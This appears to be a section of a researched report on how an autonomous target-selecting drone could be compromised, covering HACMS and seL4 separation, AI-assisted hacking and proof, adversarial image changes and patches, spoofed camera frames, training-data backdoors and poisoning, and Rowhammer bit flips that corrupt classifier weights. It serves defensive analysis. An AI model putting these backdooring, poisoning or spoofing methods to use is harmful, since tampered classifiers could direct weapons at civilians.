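Designers can't be certain they have found every entry point, so they also need to limit how far an intruder can get. The best-known experiment on this is the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started in 2012. Its engineers rebuilt software for two unmanned aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can also carry a pilot. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter because its code was open to all of them (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the helicopter, which suggests the method does not depend entirely on a few academic specialists.

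On an ordinary drone computer, all programs rely on one large operating system, and a flaw in it may let an intruder in one program alter the memory of the others. HACMS used seL4, a microkernel, which is a much smaller operating-system core that does little more than allocate memory and processor time. Every other program runs in its own compartment and can exchange data only through channels the designers listed in advance.

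Such a foundation is useful only if it has no flaws, and testing cannot establish that because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. With formal methods, engineers state mathematically what a program must do and construct a proof that the code does it in every case, and a computer checks each step. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) presents seL4 as a turning point because it is both proved and efficient enough for practical use. The proof rules out whole families of common programming errors that intruders rely on, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

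The tank-hunting drone could use the same design. Its battery software would have only one channel, for sending the charge level to the flight software. The camera software could send frames to the classifier, and the classifier could send labels and confidence scores to the target-selection rules. Only the program that loads missions could write to the list of permitted targets, and only before launch. An intruder in the battery software could still falsify the charge level, but could not add "bus" to the list. With this separation, a reviewer could reasonably accept a low rating for the battery software.

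DARPA hired professional attackers as a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They began with the aircraft's conventional software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how they entered the quadcopter through a flaw in its video camera, replaced the encryption keys that protected its control link, and flew it back to their own base. They could also have crashed or diverted the original helicopter with the access they gained.

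The attackers had much less success with the rebuilt software. At the end of each 18-month phase, the team gave them the quadcopter's software to attack. As of May 2016, they had not broken into anything HACMS had developed, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016). Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later also failed to break into the quadcopter.

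The helicopter faced a harder test because this time the attack started from inside. During flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked its central mission computer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attackers compromised some subsystems but the helicopter kept flying safely.

The engineers' proofs covered only the most critical software on each aircraft, and they relied on separation to contain the rest. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described and that the designers listed the right channels. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes a broader claim from Darren Cofer, who led the work at the contractor Rockwell Collins. He said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have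 vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", which is too broad given those limits. Still, a red team could hijack the quadcopter before the changes and failed afterwards, which is much better evidence than most security claims have.

The more serious limitation for an autonomous weapon is that HACMS protected the helicopter's ability to fly safely, which it could do without its camera. A drone that picks its targets from camera images needs those images to be accurate. An intruder in the camera software could send the classifier false frames through the channel the designers had approved, and the microkernel would deliver them as designed.

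Separation controls access, so it can guarantee that only certain programs write to the target list. But whether the drone attacks a bus also depends on whether the pictures are genuine and the model labels them correctly, which separation cannot guarantee. HACMS therefore only partly answers Vignard's claim, because a vulnerability in the battery software does not have to be a gateway to the decision, but a vulnerability in the camera software is still one.

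### AI as an attacker's tool and a defender's

HACMS needed specialists to attack the software and to prove it correct. In 2026, AI models can do much of both jobs.

In April the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its successor, Mythos 5, followed in June and was modestly better.

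Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the advance there was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the increase may reflect more searching. On curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly saves human effort by judging the severity of flaws better and raising fewer false alarms.

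The software in weapons differs from the software in these benchmarks, but not completely. One large benchmark includes real flaws in the Linux kernel, and the kind of small commercial computers that drone makers buy often run Linux. However, that benchmark switches off some standard defences, so a model that scores highly could not necessarily break into a well-configured machine.

Two other findings are more worrying for a weapon with many small flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which used the model on their own code, noticed that it could chain minor flaws into a serious attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps. Epoch AI reports that the model completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while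 every other model failed each time. A reviewer who dismisses flaws one at a time because each looks harmless is therefore taking a bigger risk than in 2018.

Defenders can now also use language models to prove security properties of software. Proving seL4 correct took about 20 person-years, more work than most projects could take on. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Processors run compiled code, so the proofs do not depend on trusting the translation from the programmer's version. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

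The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. Its test programs already marked the places where outside data enters each library, and Claude turned the tests at 239 of these places into proofs. A test shows only that a program handled the inputs someone tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. In the process, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

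For a weapon, the obvious use is in code that reads outside data, such as the software that decodes radio messages, map files and camera images. The existing proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a drone with another type of chip would need new ones. They also establish less than the seL4 proof does, so directly comparing the effort behind them would be misleading. Code that never crashes can still accept a map from the wrong person. A library that runs a classifier could be free of memory errors and still label a bus "tank", because the mistake lies in the model.

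Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the weapon's age. Developers of a new weapon can search its code with the same AI models their enemies use, fix what they find, and prove the most exposed parts correct before delivery. Older weapons are worse off. GAO warned in 2018 that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of systems designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity. The software in these systems stays the same until someone can test and install a replacement. Meanwhile, an enemy who has recovered a copy can search it again with each new model.

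## Tracing a break-in to the sensor data

Even if the tank-hunting drone isolates its programs from one another, as the HACMS aircraft did, an intruder in the camera software can send the classifier false frames. The drone may then attack the wrong thing, even though the camera records the scene correctly and the classifier works as its developers intended.

### What an intruder can do to a frame

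An intruder can remove a tank from a camera image by covering it with a copy of the surrounding road, or add one by pasting in a picture. Subtler changes can have the same effects. *TOG* (2020) describes digitally altered images that made a widely used detector miss every object in a scene, report many objects that did not exist, or mislabel a stop sign as an umbrella.

Removing an object from the sensor data can make the drone fly past its target, but it could also cause an attack. If the selection rules forbid an attack when civilian vehicles are close by, an intruder could trigger an attack on a tank by hiding the cars parked next to it.

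An intruder could also change where an object appears to be, because the drone calculates the object's location from its place in the frame and the drone's own position. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, shifting a truck 50 pixels sideways in the image moves it five metres on the map, perhaps across the edge of the permitted area.

An intruder can delay the video without editing the pictures. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second. If the intruder delays each frame by that long and the software pairs it with the drone's current position, everything on the road appears 10 metres too far ahead. An accurate timestamp would expose the delay, unless the intruder can change the timestamp too. The intruder could also replay an old recording of an empty road, which would hide anything that has arrived since.

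### Why tiny changes can be enough

Anyone who reviewed the video would notice a clumsily pasted tank, but much fainter changes can also alter the label. A simplified classifier helps to explain why.

Its input is a grey picture, 100 pixels wide and 100 high, which makes 10,000 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each value x by a weight w and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

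score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

There are only two labels, "tank" and "not a tank", so the confidence in "tank" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). A confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to a score of about 2.94.

Now an intruder changes every brightness value by 0.01, which is two or three of the 256 steps in an ordinary digital image. Where the weight is positive, the intruder makes the pixel darker, and where it is negative, lighter, so every change lowers the score. If the weights average 0.05 in size, the score falls by

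10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

That lowers it from 2.94 to −2.06, and the confidence from 95 per cent to about 11. The same changes in reverse would raise the confidence for an object from 11 per cent to 95, well above the drone's threshold of 80.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.05 in size, noise typically moves the score by about 0.05 and the confidence by a quarter of a percentage point. Developers who show that a model works on grainy images therefore learn very little about how it would handle images altered by an intruder.

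Real networks are not linear. They have many layers, separated by steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. An intruder usually has to work out the changes separately for each picture, and the calculation is reliable only for small changes. Pixels that are already black cannot get darker, and video compression may remove faint changes. The fall of 5 is therefore an illustration, not a prediction for any particular model.

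Real networks do have the same weakness, however. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, trained a small network on tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object. It labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then made slight changes across whole pictures, under five assumptions about what the attacker knew:

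| What the attacker knows | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| The complete model, weights included | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who lacks the model can train a substitute and design changes that work against it, and those changes often work against the original too. Keeping the model secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy here. Zhang and colleagues still recommend secrecy because it makes the attacker do more work. They suggest that the pictures may have been so alike that a substitute was unusually easy to build.

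Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) named *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* after an experiment with slightly altered photographs. They point out that the law of war protects school buses in normal use and that no human operator would mistake one for an ostrich, so they want a person in control as a fail-safe. That should work against faint changes, because the operator still sees a bus, but it would not work against a convincing fake tank if the operator sees the same altered video.

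### Patches that have to work outdoors

An attacker with no access to the software has to change something in the physical world, often by adding a patch, a printed pattern designed to confuse a model. The camera has to capture the pattern clearly enough despite distance, angle, light and weather. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, cite an experiment in which a self-driving car misread altered traffic signs only within half a metre of its camera and from certain angles. They add that changing a printed pattern requires reprinting it.

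RAND's study provides the strongest evidence that these difficulties matter in war. Its researchers drove a Jeep around a remote desert site, with and without printed patches, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They ran the video through three detectors and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of each. When they added the patches to images by computer instead, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches caused detection errors at low altitude, such as reporting one Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer pick out the pattern.

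Surveillance aircraft often watch from much further away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would then have to be at least as big as a football field, which rules out hiding a moving vehicle. They also calculate that a patch which fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames would still allow a correct sighting every 3.3 seconds, enough to track the vehicle. This figure assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is probably wrong, because a patch that works from one angle should also work from nearly the same angle a moment later. The main conclusion, that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective, does not depend on that figure.

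A later paper, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), is slightly less reassuring. It compares digital tests with outdoor tests of printed patches on and around cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. Woo and Lee credit the outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements are no newer than RAND's. The detector's confidence that a car was present fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, even though 60 metres is about twice the height at which RAND's patches failed. Patches surrounding the car reduced confidence most in the digital tests, but a patch on the roof generally worked better outdoors.

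The outdoor tests used only three cars, two places and a detector design from 2018. Covering the roof may itself account for part of the effect, because a random pattern there cut the detector's confidence by 29 per cent in the digital tests.

Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle or person has similar problems. According to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), patterns designed in a simulator are difficult to use directly on real vehicles. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. *VFACamou* (2026), on clothing meant to hide people from drones, reports significantly lower detection rates but states that most earlier studies neglected real conditions.

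RAND's findings about distance may apply less to attack drones than to surveillance aircraft. An attack drone flies at its target and comes well within 100 feet of it, so a patch that is useless against distant surveillance might still disrupt the drone's final approach, though RAND did not test this.

One kind of attack falls between outside deception and a software compromise. The *GlitchHiker* experiments used electromagnetic interference to disturb images after the sensor had captured them, without breaking into any software. One corrupted stripe was enough to hide, create or alter objects, with a success rate of up to 98.5 per cent. The range was at most 30 centimetres, so the attack is more plausible in a workshop than in flight. Comparing the camera's software with an approved copy would not reveal it.

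### How far the doubts apply after a break-in

RAND's doubts about patches mostly do not apply to an intruder in the camera software. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no access to the defender's network, and they excluded attacks delivered through software, which they describe as a large area of exposure. The digital test, in which detection fell to nearly zero, is a better guide for a compromised drone, because the intruder changes the frame after distance, light and weather have affected it and so does not need a pattern that survives them.

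According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), adversarial attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, while cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical for someone who already has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

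RAND has a stronger objection, which is that someone who has broken into a network can do more destructive things than alter pixels. An intruder with full control of a drone could crash it or rewrite its target list. But if the drone keeps its programs separate, the intruder may be able to reach only the camera software. Better protection for the rest of the drone therefore makes false frames more attractive. Small changes also suit an intruder who wants an attack on a bus to look like an ordinary mistake.

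RAND examined only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for later work, so its results provide little evidence about the opposite error, in which the drone labels a bus as a tank. That error is more likely to cause an unintended engagement.

RAND's researchers expect that defenders who discover a particular trick can usually retrain the model against it quickly. But *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports from an expert workshop that retraining may be expensive, may reduce normal accuracy, and may not be feasible at all. These views are compatible, because teaching a model to resist one known pattern is much easier than making it resist every possible one. Retraining also would not remove an intruder from the camera software, and the intruder could switch to pasting whole tanks into the images.

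The workshop also found that attacks on AI models had so far occurred mostly in research settings, though there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting them. The best public demonstrations of tampering with sensor data also come from laboratories and test vehicles.

### False stop signs in a test car

*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes an experiment on a Kia passenger car at Tel Aviv University. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sent their data over a network to a central PC running experimental driver-assistance software. The experiment assumed that an intruder had already taken over another device on this network and could interfere with the camera's video. Peri and Wool did not carry out that break-in.

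Peri and Wool's program inserted stop signs and red lights into the video by replacing whole frames, a strip covering less than a tenth of the frame, or only a small area around the sign. An object detector running on the received video recognised the false signs. Peri and Wool inferred that the car would brake, but they did not test this by connecting the detector to the brakes.

Peri and Wool then looked for ways to catch the false frames. Some checks examined each frame's number and time, and others looked for sudden changes in the picture or for frames that repeated exactly. Together, these checks caught a basic attack. But on 100,000 pairs of frames from public driving videos, the two checks for sudden changes did no better than guessing when the false sign covered only a small area. Peri and Wool also note that the camera's video standard relies on the receiving software to check the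 order of frames, and that one common program does not do so by default. A reviewer worried about delayed or replayed video should find out whether the receiving software makes this check.

A more active defence worked better. The PC sent the camera commands to vary the width of each frame at random by a few pixels. A false frame prepared in advance usually has the wrong width, and a sign pasted into a frame of a different width looks skewed, so the detector rarely recognises it. With eight possible widths, the defence flagged about 70 per cent of false whole frames. The longest run of false frames it missed would have lasted 0.2 seconds at a normal frame rate, but the car stops only after at least 2.5 seconds of continuous recognition.

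A weapon might have a much smaller margin than the car. If each false frame has a 30 per cent chance of escaping detection, independently of the others, three in a row will escape in about 3 per cent of attempts. An attack on the car needs about 52 in a row to escape, which is practically impossible. How long a label must last before the drone attacks is therefore also a security setting, and shortening that time to make the drone react faster helps an intruder.

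Peri and Wool acknowledge that an intruder who can overhear the requests for each width could prepare a matching image for every one. The camera could provide more thorough protection by authenticating each frame with a code that depends on a secret key. They consider this much more complex than their method, which needs no change to the camera or the driving software. For a new weapon, the extra work seems worthwhile, especially if the code also covers each frame's number and time, which would expose replays and delays. But if the intruder controls the camera's software, the false frames will carry valid codes.

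### When comparing sensors helps

The drone could also compare its camera with a different kind of sensor, such as radar. Zhang and colleagues note that a printed patch over a target would not fool radar. If the camera shows a tank where the radar shows an empty road, either a sensor has failed or someone is interfering. The comparison also works against a software intruder who can alter only one sensor's data. To get past it, an intruder would have to alter both sensors' data and make the false tank's position and speed match.

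The effect of a break-in depends partly on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Peri and Wool argue that comparing sensors would not have stopped their attack, because many automated cars are designed to react to a confident detection from a single sensor. This rule suits a car because an unnecessary stop is usually safer than a collision. A weapon would normally need the opposite rule and attack only if its sensors agree. An intruder who controlled only the camera software could then hide a real tank but could not make the weapon attack a nonexistent one. However, an enemy could also stop the attack by jamming either sensor, and commanders may be unwilling to accept that.

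RAND warns against relying on a majority vote among three sensors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had lidar, radar and a camera, and two of the three systems failed to detect her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

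Nobody had attacked the car, but an intruder who could make an object's label keep changing might exploit the same design. RAND recommends keeping a continuous record of each object and matching new detections to that record, whatever their current label. Uber made a similar change after the crash.

None of these methods works if all the data passes through one compromised computer. In Peri and Wool's car, every sensor fed the same central PC. An intruder controlling such a PC could alter the camera, radar and lidar data together, so that all three showed a tank that did not exist. The intruder could more simply change the result of the comparison instead. Adding more sensors would not help, because their data would go through the same machine. This is a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail together because they share one flaw.

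To keep the comparison useful, designers need to send authenticated data from at least two sensors to a separate computer that the intruder cannot alter and that can block the attack. This adds weight and cost, which matter a great deal on a small drone. The drones recovered in Ukraine carried cameras and a small commercial computer, which leaves little room for independent checks. If one computer handles everything, disagreement between sensors can still reveal a decoy or a broken part, but agreement is not evidence that nobody has broken in.

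## Tracing a break-in to the model that classifies targets

A drone with a tampered classifier can attack a bus even when its camera images are genuine. Suppose the tank-hunting drone authenticates every frame and compares its camera with a radar. Both sensors correctly detect a large vehicle on the road, but the classifier may still label the bus a "tank", and nothing in the sensor data will look wrong.

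The model's label for a target depends on the examples the model learned from, the weights that training produced, and the software that does the arithmetic. An intruder can tamper with any of these. Weights have two rows in the table because an intruder can change them in the stored file or in the computer's memory.

| What the intruder changes | Access needed | When | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
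| Training data | A way to add or relabel examples, or control of the company that trains the model | Before delivery | The doctored examples, if the developers kept them |
| Weights in the stored file | Write access to the file, or to whatever delivers it | After training, often before a mission | A file that differs from the approved copy |
| Weights in memory | A program running on the same computer | While the model runs | Changed numbers in memory, which vanish when the power goes off |
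| The software that runs the model | A flaw in a library, or write access to its code | During development or in use | Changed code, beside a model file that is still correct |

Poisoning the training data leaves the least evidence on the weapon itself, because the approved copy of the model is poisoned too, so the two match. If the developers delete the training data afterwards, they lose the best record of what happened.

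### How a backdoor hides behind good test results

Crude poisoning, such as labelling thousands of buses "tank", makes a model less accurate, and developers would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's classifications only when a trigger is present.

The attacker picks a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary pictures, such as a particular sticker, adds it to some training pictures of buses, and labels those pictures "tank". Only the sticker separates the mislabelled buses from the correctly labelled ones, so the model can fit both groups by treating the sticker as strong evidence for "tank" and judging everything else as before.

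In a simplified model, the result might look like this:

raw score for "tank" = ordinary score + 6 × t

Here t is 1 if the sticker is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and the 6 is an invented figure. If a bus's ordinary raw scores are 1 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 4 for "bus", the confidences without the sticker are about 4, 11 and 84 per cent, so the drone leaves the bus alone. With the sticker, the score for "tank" rises to 7 and the confidence in it to 95 per cent, above the drone's threshold of 80 per cent.

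For every picture without the sticker, the extra term is zero, and the model gives the same answers as a clean one. Developers usually measure accuracy on pictures they held back from training. If none of those pictures contains the sticker, adding more pictures without it will not reveal the backdoor.

Real networks are more complicated, but experiments have confirmed the principle. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers acted as a contractor hired to train a traffic-sign detector. They used 8,612 pictures of American roads with stop, speed limit and warning signs. For each backdoor, they pasted an image onto some of the signs, scaled to about the size of a sticky note, and labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit".

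| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who looked only at average accuracy would have had little reason to reject any of these models. The flower model even scored slightly higher than the untampered one. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points in all three, so checking each class separately might have raised some suspicion. That check would not have proved tampering, since accuracy in one class can also fall for other reasons.

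The researchers then stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign "speed limit" with 95 per cent confidence. They also found groups of artificial neurons (a network's small calculating units) that became active only when a trigger was in the picture, much like the term 6 × t.

A drone sees its targets from much further away than a car sees a road sign, so a physical trigger has the same problem with distance as the printed patches in RAND's desert tests. An intruder in the camera software could avoid this problem by adding the trigger to the frame. The enemy would then need two compromises, one during training and one after delivery, but the change to the picture could be much smaller than pasting in a tank.

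### When clean data strengthens the poison

Developers often combine pictures from several sources and would expect clean pictures to dilute any poisoned ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can have the opposite effect.

Most of their experiments used small language models, but one used a classifier for handwritten digits. They took a network that already recognised all ten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned pictures, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label "7". They also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. Afterwards, the network labelled 9.8 per cent of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7" when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the poisoned set, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. In either case, the network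 labelled no more than 0.3 per cent of the new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7" when they didn't have the patch.

This probably happens because the poisoned pictures always combine the shapes 0 to 4 with the patch, so either could predict the answer "7". The clean pictures show the same shapes with their normal labels, which leaves only the patch as a predictor. The network then also answers "7" when the patch appears on digits that were not poisoned in training. The number of clean pictures does not explain the result, because adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent.

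Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for how much of the poisoned behaviour a model shows when it meets the trigger in a new setting:

share of the behaviour = 1 ÷ (1 + b/P + b/(a + q × C))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, if the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, to 1, if they differ only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and b measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the subject of the examples (a) or to the trigger (b). With a = 50, b = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 3 per cent without clean examples and 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching ones. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

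Suppose a supplier sends a batch of truck pictures, all with a certain mark and the label "tank". If a developer trains a trial model on that batch and some ordinary bus pictures, the mark might rarely affect how the model classifies buses. Once the developer adds clean truck pictures, the model could start to classify buses with the mark as tanks. Testing each batch separately can therefore miss a danger that appears only when the batches are combined.

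The digit network and the language models are small research models, not weapon classifiers, and the experiments do not show how strong the effect would be in a large vision model. In the digit experiment, the clean data only spread an existing backdoor to other digits. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always produced a "7" with or without the clean data.

### Changing the weights after training

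An intruder who can write to the stored model file can replace it with a backdoored model trained elsewhere, without having to poison the training data. It may be even easier to edit the short list that links each of the model's outputs to a name. If output 1 means "tank" and output 3 means "bus", swapping the two names would cause buses to be labeled as tanks, even though the model's weights are unchanged. The first test flight would reveal this swap but might not reveal a backdoored model.

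Changing the weights in memory is harder, but it does not always require permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows and turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. This weakness, called Rowhammer, lets one program alter another program's data even if the operating system keeps the two apart. The seL4 proofs described earlier do not rule this out, because they assume the hardware works as specified.

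Changing a single bit can greatly change a model's weight because of how computers store numbers. Many models use 16 bits for each weight: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for its digits. If a weight is 0.5, changing the lowest digit bit makes it about 0.5005, but changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes it 32,768, which can outweigh all the other weights in the calculations that follow.

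*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large vision models. Changing one bit in each of five well-known image classifiers cut their accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, roughly what random guessing among a thousand labels would achieve.

These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of a model's accuracy. Changing two of the four bits that the researchers tried had almost no effect, because those bits were among a weight's less important digits. The researchers found no damaging change for models that store weights in 32 bits, and they could not change any bits on two other graphics processors. The attack worked only if their program shared the processor with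 the victim's model and the processor's error correction was off.

An intruder can choose the classifier's answer by planting a backdoor, but not by simply making its accuracy collapse. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to plant a backdoor in a classifier on real hardware using Rowhammer, which earlier work had only simulated. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed to change only one bit. In their tests on several sets of pictures, including traffic signs, pictures with the trigger received the chosen label in 99.6 per cent of cases on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 0.06 per cent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on models whose weights developers have compressed to save space.

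Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, question how dependable such results are. An intruder can change only the bits in weak memory cells, which make up about 0.05 per cent of all cells, according to a figure they cite, and are in different places on every chip. The attack also changes bits the intruder did not want to change, which can spoil both the backdoor and the model's ordinary accuracy. In their view, earlier studies of these attacks usually report one favourable outcome on one device.

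Roy and colleagues' own method takes the weaknesses of a particular chip into account from the start. On three memory chips and two small image models, the trigger worked close to 90 per cent of the time, and accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83 per cent. The trigger's success rate is lower than 99.6 per cent but probably a more realistic guide. The intruder also has to know the complete model and measure the target chip's weak cells in advance. Roy and colleagues had in mind cloud services and similar computers that run the same model for a long time.

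A drone fits these conditions poorly. It may fly for less than an hour, and an intruder would have to repeat the measurements for each drone because the weak cells differ. Poisoned training data, by contrast, affects every drone that receives the model. If the drone's programs are not separated from one another, an intruder in one of them can overwrite the weights without causing memory faults. Memory faults are therefore mainly a concern for well-designed weapons whose owners rely on separation.

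### Flaws in the software that runs the model

A model needs a software library to read its weights and carry out its calculations. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) report that several researchers had found vulnerabilities in the large image-processing libraries that learned classifiers depend on. Attackers could use these flaws to modify incoming sensor data or run their own code on the system.

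An intruder whose code runs inside the classifier's program can set its output to any label and confidence score. This works even if the model's weights and training data are sound, because the intruder bypasses the model. The attack takes ordinary hacking skill and no knowledge of machine learning. However, Topcu and colleagues were summarizing other people's findings after a series of workshops, and they give no figures for how often such attacks succeed.

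*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that used memory faults to gain full read and write access to a graphics processor's memory, then altered code running there. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the attack changed a single instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library that does the mathematics for most modern AI systems. The accuracy of major image-recognition models fell from as much as 80 per cent to roughly zero, while response time hardly changed.

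The university describes this sabotage as "all but undetectable", but only certain checks would miss it. A program that watched response times would miss it, and so would one that compared the model file with an approved copy, since nobody had changed the model. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that its attack on running code evaded all known defences because they examine the model and not the code underneath it. But a model that gets nearly every answer wrong would fail a test on a handful of familiar pictures.

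These experiments are the most direct evidence for Vignard's claim about a gateway. In each case, a weakness in a memory chip or ordinary software, unrelated to machine learning, changed how a model classified a picture. The backdoor experiments support the claim more strongly than the collapses because the attacker chose which wrong answer the model gave.

However, the evidence covers only the last part of the path from break-in to model. The researchers started with their own program already running on the computer, so they did not have to break in from outside. They also worked with research models, mostly on workstations and servers. Small computers for drones often use other types of memory, which a designer would have to test separately.

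### Keeping records and signing the model

Developers can start by recording where each training picture came from, who labelled it and who has edited it since. They can also store a hash of each picture, a kind of checksum that is extremely hard to match with an altered file. If they later discover that one supplier sent doctored pictures, the records show which models learned from them.

Records of where training data came from cannot show that its labels are correct. A dishonest employee at a trusted supplier can produce poisoned pictures with flawless paperwork. If the developers adapted a downloaded model, they might not know what its original makers trained it on, so the records may stop there. The results from Clarke and colleagues raise another problem, which is that a source can look harmless when auditors examine it separately. Reviewers should therefore ask for tests of a model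 trained on the complete mixture of sources, and also for the earlier versions, to see whether adding a source changed the model's behaviour.

Signing protects the model after training. The developer calculates a hash of the model file and uses a private key to sign that hash. The drone holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. An enemy who captures the drone and extracts its key therefore cannot use it to sign a false model, as they could if the developer and drone shared a secret key.

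In 2017, *BadNets* examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-made models, and recommended that model repositories require signatures. Twenty-two entries gave no hash. One well-liked entry listed a hash that did not match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. *BadNets* suggested that the owner had probably forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker who replaced the file would have produced the same mismatch. The example shows that a hash is useful only if somebody, or preferably the loading software, always checks it. It comes from a public website in the early days of model sharing, so it is not evidence about current military practice.

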